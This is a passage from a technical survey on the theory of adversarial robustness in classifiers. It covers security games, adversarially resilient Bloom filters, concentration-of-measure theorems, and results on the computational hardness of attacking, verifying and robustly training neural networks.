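If the learner runs in polynomial time and an efficient algorithm can sample from D, the challenger can run efficiently. Anyone who claims to have broken the classifier can then prove it by playing the game and winning noticeably more often than R(n). Garg and colleagues therefore call computational robustness falsifiable, in a sense that the cryptographer Moni Naor defined in 2003. Some security games lack this property because they have no efficient challenger.

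Suppose a company claims a computational risk of 0.05, but an attacker can win 15% of the time. In 1,000 rounds, the attacker will win about 150. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of that many wins would be below 3 in a billion if the claim were true. The attacker doesn't have to reveal its method, only the altered inputs. In general, exposing an excess of γ over the claimed risk takes on the order of 1/γ² rounds. If the claim is about a learner, each round includes a new training run, which would take a lot of compute for a large network. If it is about a fixed classifier, each round needs only a fresh test input. Nobody has an exact sampler for real photographs, but the experiment can use a large enough pool of independently drawn examples.

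Under the error-region rule, the challenger can check whether the attacker has won only if it can compute the correct label of x′, and there may be no efficient way to do that. Finitely many games can refute a concrete claim but not an asymptotic one, since the negligible term may still be large at the values of n tested.

Attackers losing many games does not prove that failing inputs are infeasible to find, because that claim covers every attacker within the size limit, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

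### Bloom filters

Data structures offer a precedent for this kind of definition, in a setting where failing inputs must exist. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set S, used to test whether an input x is in S. It always returns yes for members, and for any given non-member it returns yes (a false positive) with probability at most ε. A filter for n elements drawn from a large enough universe needs at least about n log₂(1/ε) bits. For a million email addresses and ε = 1/1,000, that is about 10 bits per address, however long the addresses are.

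A Bloom filter can save memory only by allowing false positives. Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, prove that if a filter uses m bits, then for nearly every set of n elements it answers yes on at least a fraction ε₀/8 of all possible elements, where ε₀ = 2^(−m/n). The claim that no failing inputs exist is therefore false for any useful filter.

The usual bound on errors assumes that queries don't depend on the filter's random choices. An attacker who sees the answers can violate this assumption. For example, a mail server might use a Bloom filter to store approved senders, and a spammer could test addresses by writing to an account of their own. Naor and Yogev therefore define resilience by a game:

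1. The attacker chooses a set S of n elements.
2. The challenger builds a filter for S, using random choices that the attacker can't see.
3. The attacker makes up to t queries, each of which may depend on the answers so far.
4. The attacker names an element that is not in S and that it has not queried. It wins if the filter answers yes.

The filter is resilient if every polynomial-time attacker wins with probability at most ε, so ε corresponds to R(n). The definition has no starting input or perturbation budget. Resilience means that an attacker can't predict a new false positive any better than by guessing. The attacker can still find false positives by chance, since at ε = 1/1,000 about a thousand random queries will produce one. This goal suits a web cache, for example, because the cache stores a page after a false positive triggers a search for it, so repeating the query doesn't trigger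 another wasted search.

Naor and Yogev prove that compact, resilient Bloom filters exist if and only if one-way functions exist. Such a filter is easy to build with a pseudorandom permutation, a keyed scrambling function that no efficient attacker can distinguish from a random one. These permutations can be constructed from one-way functions. The filter scrambles each element with a secret key before storing it or looking it up. The underlying filter therefore receives what look like random elements, so an attacker gains only a negligible advantage by choosing queries carefully. The only extra memory is for the key. Naor and Yogev's implementation used the AES cipher, which most modern processors have special instructions for, and was essentially as fast as insecure filters.

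For the converse, suppose that there are no one-way functions, so that an efficient algorithm can invert any efficiently computable function on most inputs. Consider a filter whose memory doesn't change when it answers queries. (Naor and Yogev also handle filters whose memory does change.) The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker queries t random elements and records the answers.
2. It considers the function that takes a set, the filter's random choices and t elements, and returns those elements with the filter's answers. This function is efficiently computable, so the attacker can invert it on the recorded data. That gives a set and some random choices, probably not the real ones, that produce the same t answers.
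3. It builds the corresponding filter, which serves as an imitation of the real one.
4. It searches the imitation for a new element with the answer yes and submits that element.

The imitation is accurate because there are only 2^m possible memory states. If a state disagrees with the real filter on more than a share ε₀/100 of all elements, it matches the filter on 1,000m/ε₀ random queries with probability at most e^(−10m). Even with 2^m states, there is almost no chance that any such state matches on every query. The attack succeeds with probability at least 2/3. The constants are large, and the attack would need about 10^13 queries for the filter of a million addresses, so this is an asymptotic result rather than a practical attack.

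If the attacker's queries are limited, a filter can do without the cryptography but needs more memory. Naor and Yogev construct a filter that withstands t queries from an attacker with unlimited computing power, using on the order of n log(1/ε) + t bits.

The keyed construction doesn't transfer directly to classifiers because it scrambles its inputs. Scrambling does no harm in a Bloom filter, which treats similar elements as unrelated, but it would destroy the patterns in a photograph that a classifier learns from.

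### Learned Bloom filters

A learned Bloom filter puts a classifier in front of an ordinary Bloom filter. The classifier scores each element, and if the score reaches a threshold, the learned filter reports the element as a member of the set. All other elements go to the ordinary filter, which stores the members that the classifier missed. This can save memory if the members have something in common, as malicious web addresses often do.

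The classifier also gives attackers a new way to find false positives. They can change a few bits of an element that it wrongly accepts to get more such elements, or remove the "s" from "https" in a harmless web address to get it accepted. These elements never reach the backup filter, so protecting that filter with a key doesn't help. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) extends Naor and Yogev's game to this case. The attacker in the extended game doesn't know the secret keys but can also run the filter's construction and training procedures on sets of its choice, which the paper treats as giving it knowledge of the learned model.

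In their main design, the classifier only chooses which of two ordinary filters answers a query, and each filter scrambles its elements with its own key. Any false positive must therefore come from a keyed filter. If both filters are resilient at error rate ε, so is the whole structure, up to a negligible term. This requires extra memory for a second backup filter and two keys.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the classifier, and it holds even if the attacker supplies the training data. So Almashaqbeh and colleagues have secured a system that contains a classifier without making the classifier any harder to fool. Fooling it can still help an attacker if the two filters have different error rates. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts 1% of non-members and sends them to a filter with a 20% error rate, while the rest go to a filter with a 0.1% error rate. The system then wrongly accepts an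 ordinary non-member about 0.3% of the time. An attacker who can fool the classifier at will can send every query to the weaker filter and succeed 20% of the time.

Security also depends heavily on what the attacker can see. A filter that stores its secret key alongside its data remains secure against an attacker who can only make queries, but an attacker who can read its memory breaks it immediately. *LSM Trees in Adversarial Environments* (2025) protects Bloom filters in a common type of database against bounded attackers. It suggests that learned filters might improve performance there but does not test this.

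Almashaqbeh and colleagues also adapt a stricter game by Naor and Oved, in which the attacker may decline to name an element. The attacker gains 1/ε for a correct guess, loses 1/(1 − ε) for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining, so random guessing earns zero on average. A filter is secure if no efficient attacker can expect more than a negligible profit. Consider a filter that normally gives attackers a 1% chance of success, but has a 1% chance of being built so badly that it answers yes to everything. An attacker who always has to guess wins about 2% of the time, so the filter is secure under the original game at ε = 0.02. An attacker who may decline can make a few queries first and guess only if every answer is yes, for an expected profit of about 0.5. Garg and colleagues' game for learners also misses this kind of failure, because an attacker in it can't earn anything extra by recognising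 the one training run in a hundred that went wrong.

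## Theorems on when failing inputs must exist

A Bloom filter has failing inputs because its memory is too small to record a set exactly. Many classifiers must also have failing inputs, but for a geometric reason. In many high-dimensional spaces, if a set of inputs has a small but fixed probability, such as 1%, nearly every other input is close to some member of that set. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. So if a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, almost every input has a failing input nearby.

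### A 1% error rate on random bit strings

The 3,072-value image from the introduction is a string of n = 24,576 bits, at 8 bits per value. Suppose the data distribution is uniform over all such strings and a classifier is wrong on a set E containing 1% of them. Two random strings differ in about 12,288 bits, but most strings differ from some member of E in far fewer.

Let f(x) be the smallest number of flips that turns x into a member of E. Flipping one bit changes f(x) by at most 1. For any function like this, McDiarmid's inequality limits how often it falls far below its average a:

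Pr[f(x) ≤ a − t] ≤ e^(−2t²/n).

The same limit applies to the chance that f(x) ≥ a + t. The result then takes three steps:

1. Members of E have f(x) = 0, so Pr[f(x) ≤ 0] = 0.01. Setting t = a gives 0.01 ≤ e^(−2a²/n), and therefore a ≤ √(n ln(100)/2) ≈ 238.
2. Solving e^(−2t²/n) = 0.01 gives t ≈ 238 again, so at most 1% of strings are 238 or more flips further from E than the average.
3. At least 99% of strings are therefore within about 238 + 238 = 476 flips of an error, which is 1.9% of their bits.

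The argument does not depend on the shape of E, so it applies to every classifier with this error rate, however it was designed or trained. E is hardest for an attacker to reach when it consists of the strings with the fewest ones, and in that case 99% of strings are within about 365 flips of it.

Lowering the error rate helps very little. At one error in a million, the same calculation gives 650 flips instead of 476. For the average string to be 2,458 flips (10% of its bits) from an error, the error rate would have to be below 10^−213. The argument doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors, since E is then empty, but no test on random samples could distinguish that classifier from one with an error rate of 10^−20.

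### The general theorem

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extend this reasoning to any space with a distance and a probability distribution. They use the concentration function α(b), the largest probability that can remain further than b from a set whose own probability is at least one half. In a concentrated space, α(b) is tiny even for small b. Their theorem uses the error-region definition of failure. If the classifier's error rate is greater than α(b₁), and γ is at least α(b₂), then

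R(h, b₁ + b₂) ≥ 1 − γ.

The proof first shows that more than half of all inputs are within b₁ of an error. If they weren't, the inputs further than b₁ from every error would have probability at least one half, so all but α(b₁) of the space would be within b₁ of them. Since the errors have probability greater than α(b₁), at least one error would be within b₁ of one of these inputs, which is a contradiction. Expanding this majority by b₂ then covers all but γ of the space.

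Many familiar spaces are concentrated enough for this to matter. In a normal Lévy family, α(b) is at most k₁e^(−k₂b²n) for constants k₁ and k₂, with distances scaled so that typical inputs are about 1 apart. The required budget is then

b = √(ln(k₁/ε)/(k₂n)) + √(ln(k₁/γ)/(k₂n)),

where ε is the error rate. It shrinks like 1/√n as the dimension grows. (Counted in flipped bits, where typical distances grow like n, it grows like √n.) The list of such families includes:

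- spheres, balls and cubes under Euclidean distance
- Gaussian distributions under Euclidean distance
- product distributions, in which every position takes its value independently of the others, under Hamming distance, the number of positions that differ
- permutations under Hamming distance
- rotations in high dimensions

Mahloujifar and colleagues remark that natural spaces seem more likely than not to be Lévy families. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the same kind of geometry to networks with random weights.

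A similar result holds for prediction change. If two labels each have substantial probability, nearly every input is close to both regions, so most inputs are close to the boundary between them. This applies even to a perfect classifier, although the new label it predicts is correct, as in the threshold example.

### Spheres, generated images and cubes

Earlier proofs covered particular spaces and usually gave better constants. Diochnos and colleagues had treated uniform bit strings. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, used a task where the correct rule is obvious. Inputs lie on one of two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to say which. They prove that if a classifier errs on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

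Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve variable exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions, this is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million.

They trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and found no errors among 20 million new ones. A gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. In sixty other training runs, covering three network designs and five sizes of training set, the distances to errors were close to the theoretical maximum for the networks' error rates.

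They weren't as robust as the task allowed, because a rule that compares a point's length with 1.15 classifies every point on both spheres correctly. A network with squared activations can express such a rule, and with unlimited training data it learned one that made no errors. With a million examples, more than half of its 500 coefficients fell outside the range needed for perfect accuracy, although errors were too rare for random testing to find. Even when Gilmer and colleagues started the network at a perfect solution, adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 training steps, because training minimises average loss, which very rare errors hardly affect. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another way to produce a robust classifier for the two spheres. So the theorem shows that a classifier that makes errors is vulnerable, but a classifier can avoid errors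 in this task.

To model real images more closely, *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth function g generates each image from a vector z of independent Gaussian values. The argument relies on how much sets in Gaussian space grow when one adds a border of fixed width. In the plane, a disc gains the least area of any region of its size. In Gaussian space, the regions that grow least are half-spaces, which lie on one side of a flat boundary, as *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains.

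Suppose a classifier gives two labels equally often. Then at most 4.6% of vectors z are more than a distance of 2 from a vector with the other label. The worst case for the attacker, which reaches this percentage, is when each label covers a half-space. The bound is the same in any dimension, although the typical length of z grows like the square root of the dimension. If the generator g never stretches a distance by more than a factor L, at least 95% of generated images are within 2L of an image with the other label.

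The smaller L is, the stronger the result. If a change of size 2L can turn a cat into a dog, the theorem shows only that the generator can produce both animals. Fawzi and colleagues report that their bounds give informative baselines on several datasets, and they also prove that some perturbations work against different classifiers with low error. But the bounds apply to a generator's images, and any conclusion about photographs depends on how well the generator reproduces them, including in rare cases.

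*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) considers inputs on a sphere or in a cube whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1, as pixel values do. Its theorems allow non-uniform distributions, provided the data are not too concentrated in a small part of the space. "Concentrated" here means bunched together, which is almost the opposite of its sense in "concentration of measure". If the data are bunched together, facts about the whole space may not apply to them.

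This condition matters a lot in the bit-string example. Suppose that images are spread evenly over only 2^12,288 of the 2^24,576 possible strings, as one would expect if they could be compressed to half their length. Each image is then 2^12,288 times as likely as it would be under the uniform distribution, so a negligible fraction of all strings could contain every image. If one label covers half of all strings, the calculation above now guarantees only that 99% of images are within about 10,325 flips of that half. That is 42% of the bits, which is too many to count as a small perturbation.

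The guarantee also depends on the choice of distance. When distance is the largest change to any one value, the cube theorem gives no useful guarantee in high dimensions. For example, suppose that inputs are uniform in the cube and a classifier errs exactly when the first value is below 0.01, so its error rate is 1%. An attacker who can change every value by up to 0.03 can reach an error only from inputs whose first value is below 0.04, so the robust risk is 4%, however many other values there are. Changes of the same size were enough to fool the linear classifier in the introduction because its score added up small effects from all 3,072 values. Under this distance, the error rate alone doesn't determine vulnerability, which also depends on the shape of the error set.

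### Measuring concentration in image data

Whether these theorems explain the failures of real image classifiers depends partly on how concentrated real images are. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed estimating this from a dataset. For a given error rate and budget, they look for a region that contains at least that share of the images and has as few other images as possible within the budget of it. If only 20% of images lie in the best such region or within the budget of it, concentration can't force a robust risk above 20%. Much of the vulnerability of a classifier with a robust risk of 50% would then have another cause.

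The method searches only a restricted collection of regions, simple enough that results on the sample carry over to the distribution. Searching every possible region would make any dataset look free of concentration. In a sample of 50,000 photographs, for example, nearly all pairs may be further apart than the budget, so one could choose 500 photographs, call them the errors, and find no others within the budget. As the sample grows, the collection can become richer, and the estimate provably converges to the true value.

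*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) later refined the search by using half-spaces as the candidate regions. It estimates intrinsic robustness, the highest robustness that any classifier with at least a given error rate could achieve. On standard image benchmarks, the estimates were considerably higher than the robustness of the best classifiers of the time. This is evidence against concentration as the main cause of those classifiers' vulnerability.

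The search looks for a region of errors with few images nearby, which doesn't show that anyone can train the more robust classifiers. Real classifiers make their errors elsewhere, often on images that people also find ambiguous. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) accounts for this by considering only regions where the labels are sufficiently uncertain. With fewer regions to choose from, the best one has at least as many images nearby, so the estimated limit on robustness becomes stricter and probably more realistic. The new estimate still doesn't show whether a learning algorithm can confine the errors to that region.

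### From existence to search

The bit-string theorem proves that an error lies within 476 flips of nearly every string, but it doesn't show which bits to flip. Flipping bits at random fails, as random noise did against the linear classifier. For example, suppose the error set E contains the strings with the fewest ones. Moving a typical string into E requires changing 182 of its ones to zeros. Flipping 476 bits at random changes the number of ones by only about 22, and the chance of losing 182 is below 1 in 10^15.

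Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, prove that a cleverer attacker succeeds in polynomial time whenever the inputs have a product distribution, the budget counts changed positions, and the error rate is a fixed constant. The attacker needs a way to sample inputs and to query both the classifier and the ground truth. It works through the input from left to right and keeps track of one number, the chance that the input would end up in E if all the remaining positions were filled at random. It estimates this chance by trying many random completions and counting how many the classifier gets wrong. At each position:

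1. If some value would raise the chance by at least a threshold τ, the attacker uses that value.
2. If no value would, but the original value would lower the chance by τ or more, the attacker replaces it with one that doesn't lower the chance.
3. Otherwise, it leaves the position alone.

After the last position nothing is random, so the chance is either 0 or 1, and the attacker has won if it is 1. Each position the attacker leaves alone moves the chance by less than τ. These moves have no downward trend, so they largely cancel and add up to only about τ√n. The attacker sets τ low enough that they are very unlikely to bring the chance down to 0 from its initial value, the error rate μ. The attacker's changes push the chance up, and since it can't exceed 1, the attacker makes only about 1/τ of them.

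To raise the error rate from μ to ρ, the attack changes on average at most

(2/μ) · √(n ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

positions. For a fixed μ this grows like √n, as in the existence theorem, but the factor 2/μ is expensive. Going from 1% to 99% on the 24,576-bit strings gives a bound of about 72,000 changes, nearly three times the number of bits.

Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, removed this problem by having the attacker look at ratios. Raising the chance from 1% to 2% now counts as much as raising it from 40% to 80%. The logarithm of the chance has to rise by ln(1/μ) in total. Each change contributes at least λ, the new threshold, while the untouched positions together lose at most nλ²/2 on average. This gives

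λ · (average number of changes) − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/μ).

With the best choice of λ, the average number of changes is at most √(2n ln(1/μ)), or about 476 for the strings with a 1% error rate. That is twice the existence theorem's bound of 238 on the average distance. This calculation assumes the attacker knows every chance exactly. The real algorithm has to estimate them and stops if the chance becomes too small to estimate, but Etesami and colleagues prove that a constant times √(n ln(1/(μδ))) changes is still enough for it to succeed with probability 1 − δ. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for any error rate that is at least one over a polynomial in n.

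They also prove that an efficient attacker must adapt its queries to earlier answers and must query inputs far from the original, even though it is looking for a nearby one. The random completions meet the second requirement because early in the attack they share only a few positions with the original.

### Why hardness cannot help here

The attacker uses only answers to its queries, not the classifier's weights or design, so it succeeds against a classifier built from a cipher as well as against a linear one. No cryptographic assumption can change this, because the proof works for every function with a non-negligible error rate. In the security game, computational risk is close to 1 once the budget is a suitable multiple of √n, with an extra logarithmic factor if the error rate shrinks as n grows. Letting the classifier output ⋆ helps only if undetected errors become negligibly rare, since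 the attacker can take E to be the set of inputs that get a wrong answer other than ⋆.

A polynomial running time doesn't guarantee that an attack is practical on a system of fixed size. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's bound on the running time of their attack grows like n^12 and also like 1/(μ(1 − ρ))^5. For the bit strings, the bound exceeds 10^72 steps, ignoring constants, far more than the 10^38 hashes needed for a generic collision search on SHA-256. This upper bound is probably very loose, but it doesn't show that anyone could run the attack on this example. Having to query the ground truth could be a more serious obstacle. If the ground truth is a person's judgement, the attacker would have to ask someone to label an enormous number of random strings. An attacker who only wants to change the classifier's prediction doesn't need these labels.

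The theorem also leaves several cases open:

- Budgets well below √n changes. The attack gives no guarantee there, and failing inputs may not even exist.
- Negligible error rates. Random completions will then almost never reveal an error.
- Other distances. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody listed Gaussian inputs under Euclidean distance as an open question. Etesami and colleagues proved a version for Gaussian inputs when the distance is the sum of the absolute changes. As Garg and colleagues point out, the original result also doesn't cover the largest change to any one value.
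- Distributions whose positions depend on one another. Garg and colleagues' signature-based constructions are outside the theorem's reach for this reason.

### Natural images

The attack is hard to apply to photographs mainly because their pixels depend on one another. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, whereas a product distribution over pixels produces something like television static. If the attacker keeps the top half of a landscape and fills the rest with independent random values, the classifier's error rate on the result is weak evidence about its errors on landscapes.

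One could draw the completions from real images that share the same top half, if that were possible. Etesami and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent positions, but in that version each change affects how all later positions are drawn. Changing one pixel in the sky might produce a different landscape underneath. The attacker would directly change only a few pixels, but the final image could differ from the original almost everywhere, so it wouldn't be a small perturbation of a given photograph. Etesami and colleagues say that their attacks don't rule out robust classifiers for images or voice.

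For natural data, the theorems are most useful as counterexamples to general arguments. A low error rate doesn't guarantee that a classifier is robust, since this fails for uniform bit strings even at one error in a million. Cryptographic hardness can't protect every accurate classifier either, because it can't protect one with a non-negligible error rate on those strings. A successful defence for photographs would have to rely on some difference between photographs and random strings. The measurements of concentration suggest that such a difference may exist, since they show regions where a classifier could err without making most other images vulnerable. They don't provide a classifier that confines its errors to those regions.

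## Hardness of attacking, verifying and training classifiers

For photographs, the concentration theorems do not guarantee that a failing input exists or show how to find one. An attacker therefore has to study the particular network to find out whether any input within the budget of a given photograph gets a different label, and so does anyone who wants to prove that none does. Theorists have studied this problem mostly for ReLU networks, which compute their scores using only addition, multiplication by fixed numbers, and the function relu(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0.

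### Writing a logical formula as a network

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that deciding whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies given linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs is NP-complete. A problem is NP-complete if its solutions can be checked efficiently and every other problem with efficiently checkable solutions can be efficiently translated into it. An efficient algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve them all efficiently and break most of cryptography.

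The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses with three terms each, such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to choose true or false for every variable so that all the clauses are true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not b" is 1 − b, and a small piece of network computes the whole clause:

1 − relu(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

| a, b, c | True terms | 1 − a − (1 − b) − c | Value of the clause |
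|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | one | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | two | −1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | three | −2 | 1 |

The other four choices make one or two terms true, so they also give 1. The values of m clauses therefore add up to m only if every clause is true, so an input that gives the output m satisfies the formula. Without the relu, a clause's value would be its number of true terms, and a clause with three true terms could make up for a false clause elsewhere.

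Network inputs are real numbers, however, and halves spoil the translation. If every variable is 1/2, the three terms of any clause add up to 3/2, so every clause has the value 1 and the output is m even for a contradictory formula. The network therefore needs an extra output for each variable x:

relu(x − 1/2) + relu(1/2 − x)

This output is the distance from x to 1/2. If x lies between 0 and 1, requiring the output to equal 1/2 forces x to be 0 or 1.

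The appendix by Katz and colleagues uses a different expression, relu(ε − x) + relu(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, and requires it to lie between 0 and ε. Every x from 0 to 1 meets this requirement, so as printed it doesn't exclude the halves. The theorem is still true, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in both parts of the proof. The other part has to show that solutions are easy to check, and Katz and colleagues had simply proposed running the network on the input. As *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) points out, this puts no limit on how many digits the input might need. One fix is to specify only whether each relu receives a positive or a negative number. The network is then linear, and linear programming can find a suitable input, or show that there is none, in polynomial time.

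Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values, one of them zero. So the hardness doesn't depend on having many layers or finely tuned weights.

### Attacking a network and training a robust one

An attacker's problem is more specific than the one above, because the limits have to describe a ball around an input x and the output has to be a different label from x's. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that this version is also NP-complete for all the usual distances between images. They set every value of x to 1/2. Their network treats values above 1/2 as true and the rest as false. It returns label 0 at x, and everywhere else it returns label 1 exactly when the formula is true. An adversarial example therefore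 gives a solution to the formula. Only the direction each value moves in matters, so a smaller ball doesn't make the problem easier.

If inputs have a fixed precision, as image files do, two relus can act as an exact switch. If distinct values always differ by at least μ, then (relu(z) − relu(z − μ))/μ is 0 when z is zero or negative and 1 when z is positive.

The complementary problem, deciding whether a network has no adversarial example near x, is coNP-complete. If NP ≠ coNP, as is widely conjectured, some networks are robust at x but have no short certificate of it.

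Training for robustness appears to be harder still. The trainer needs weights θ that meet this condition:

there is a θ such that, for every x′ in B(x, ε), h_θ(x′) = h_θ(x).

Even checking a proposed θ requires proving that no adversarial example exists. Robust training therefore has the form "there is … such that for every …", and problems of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Theorists conjecture that even a machine that solved any NP problem in one step could not solve all of them efficiently. Marro and Lombardi prove that robust training is among the hardest problems at this level, even for a single input. Their proof uses a formula with two groups of variables. The trainer sets the first group through the weights, the attacker sets the second through the input, and the weights are robust if no choice by the attacker makes the formula true.

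This proof fixes most of the network and restricts the remaining weights to 0 or 1. It depends on these restrictions, because a trainer who could set every weight freely could meet the condition by setting them all to zero, which gives every input the same label. In practice, the need for accuracy rules out this trivial solution, but the theorem doesn't require accuracy.

Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. They note that logical problems of the second-level form are also much harder in practice than plain satisfiability. This is only an analogy, and they also list simpler explanations: an attacker can work on one input at a time and study the finished defence, while a defender must cover a large part of the input space in advance.

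### Checking each input as it arrives

The asymmetry concerns defences trained into the network's weights. Marro and Lombardi reverse it with Counter-Attack, a defence that leaves the network unchanged and checks each input as it arrives. Counter-Attack runs an exact attack on the input x′, meaning one that finds an adversarial example within ε of x′ whenever one exists. It returns a warning if the attack succeeds and the network's label otherwise.

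Suppose an attacker, even one with unlimited computing power, moves x by at most ε to x′ and this changes the network's label. Then x lies within ε of x′ and has a different label, so the exact attack on x′ succeeds and triggers the warning.

The guarantee takes a lot of computation because each answer requires solving an NP-hard problem. Counter-Attack also rejects every ordinary input that lies within ε of an input the classifier labels differently, and the share of such inputs is the boundary volume at radius ε. If a network has adversarial examples near almost every photograph, Counter-Attack will reject almost every photograph. Marro and Lombardi therefore present the method as a complement to robust training.

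An attacker with a budget larger than ε needs an x′ that has a new label and shares it with every point within ε. This problem again has the "there is … such that for every …" form, and Marro and Lombardi prove that it is among the hardest at the second level. Attacking the defence is therefore one level higher than running it, which is an NP problem. They also show that this gap cannot exceed one level for any classifier, so attacking a classifier that runs in polynomial time is at most an NP problem.

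The attack can still be easy. For example, if Counter-Attack uses a radius of 0.2 with the earlier rule that labels numbers of at least 0 "positive", an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move 0.25 to −0.21, which gets the label "negative" without a warning. Marro and Lombardi also expect attacks with budgets far above ε to be easy in practice.

### Why these results protect no particular network

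Under the usual conjectures, the NP-completeness of attacks and the second-level result imply that every efficient algorithm fails on some networks, but they don't make a given network safe. The proofs build their networks from logical formulas, and Marro and Lombardi say they chose these networks without considering how likely they are to arise naturally, so the networks that people train may all be easy to attack.

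The linear classifier from the introduction is easy to verify because its weights determine which permitted change is the most damaging. If that change doesn't flip the label, no adversarial example exists.

Marro and Lombardi's own experiments suggest that small trained networks are easy to attack too. They trained networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters on handwritten digits and small photographs, some by ordinary methods and some for robustness. For about 2,300 test images from each dataset, they compared the nearest adversarial example found by seven quick methods, most of them gradient searches, with the nearest one that exists, according to an exact solver. The examples found by the quick methods were on average 4.1% farther away than the nearest ones for digits and 2.2% farther for photographs. A faster version of the same attacks did about as well and took roughly eight hours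 on one desktop computer, while the main comparison, including the exact solver, took about 45,000 core-hours. The averages leave out images for which the solver could not prove it had found the nearest example, about 12% of the digits and 16% of the photographs, and these may have been the harder cases. Still, an attacker rarely needs the nearest example, and for most images the quick methods came very close to it.

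The designer of a classifier would need a method of producing networks that are hard to attack in nearly every case, so, as with ciphers, worst-case hardness is not enough.

### Robust classifiers that no efficient learner finds

Hardness can also affect the learner, which has only examples to work from. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why all known learning methods produced vulnerable classifiers: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet thought of the right algorithm.

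They argued against a shortage of data. Suppose that one of N candidate classifiers has robust risk at most δ. A learner who picks the candidate with the lowest robust risk on the training data will probably get a risk of at most δ + δ′ from on the order of

((δ + δ′)/δ′²) · ln N

examples. For 2^1,000 candidates and δ = δ′ = 0.01, this is about 140,000, ignoring constant factors. But trying 2^1,000 candidates one by one is hopeless, so the obstacle could be computation.

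Bubeck and his co-authors constructed a task in which a linear rule is accurate and a robust classifier exists, but finding the robust one takes exponentially many statistical queries. A statistical query returns an average over the data distribution, with a small error, rather than individual examples. The theorem covers most known learning methods, including gradient descent, because they can work with such averages. It doesn't cover nearest-neighbour classification, which needs individual examples, although Bubeck and his co-authors believe the task is hard for every method.

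Later that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee et al., 2018) replaced the restriction on the learner with a cryptographic assumption. The classifier has to distinguish random strings from the output of a generator built on a large number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can do this efficiently, but nobody else can, assuming it is hard to recognise which numbers are squares modulo N.

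Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found that the efficient classifier in this task copes with only a constant number of changed bits, because it tries every possible set of changes. With strings of 1,000 bits and five changes, there are already about 8 × 10^12 sets. They constructed a task that tolerates far more changes and needs only the weaker assumption that one-way functions exist. The data come from the following procedure:

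1. Choose a secret key k for a pseudorandom function F_k. This function turns an n-bit string into one bit, and without the key no efficient algorithm can tell its values from coin tosses.
2. For each example, draw a random string x and a label y, which is 0 or 1. Append F_k(x) to x if y = 0, and the opposite bit if y = 1.
3. Encode the result with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy for a decoder to undo a limited number of changes.
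4. Put the label y in front as an extra bit.

An ordinary learner immediately finds a perfect classifier, which returns the first bit. An efficient robust classifier also exists. It ignores the first bit, decodes the rest, and uses the key to check whether the last bit of the decoded string equals F_k(x). If the strings are m bits long, this classifier withstands changes to m/8 bits, or 128 bits out of 1,024.

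No efficient learner can find a classifier that withstands even one changed bit. The attacker sets the first bit of every input to 0, so the classifier must determine the label from the remaining bits. Doing so noticeably better than chance would require predicting F_k on new strings without the key. The examples may well contain enough information to determine the key, but no efficient algorithm can extract it. The same attack works against every efficiently learned classifier and takes almost no computation.

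If a random function replaces F_k, there is no key, and no efficient robust classifier exists, although an inefficient one does. This version needs no unproven assumption, but producing its data is inefficient.

In a second construction by Degwekar and colleagues, a learner understands the data well enough to generate new examples but still can't classify robustly. The construction assumes that it is hard to recognise slightly corrupted codewords of a random code (the "learning parity with noise" problem). One label covers the codewords and the other covers the same strings with every bit flipped. A learner can easily generate new examples of both, but can't tell them apart after an attacker adds random noise. With a secret key, robust classification is again possible, this time against a number of changes proportional to √m.

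### Whether natural tasks could be like this

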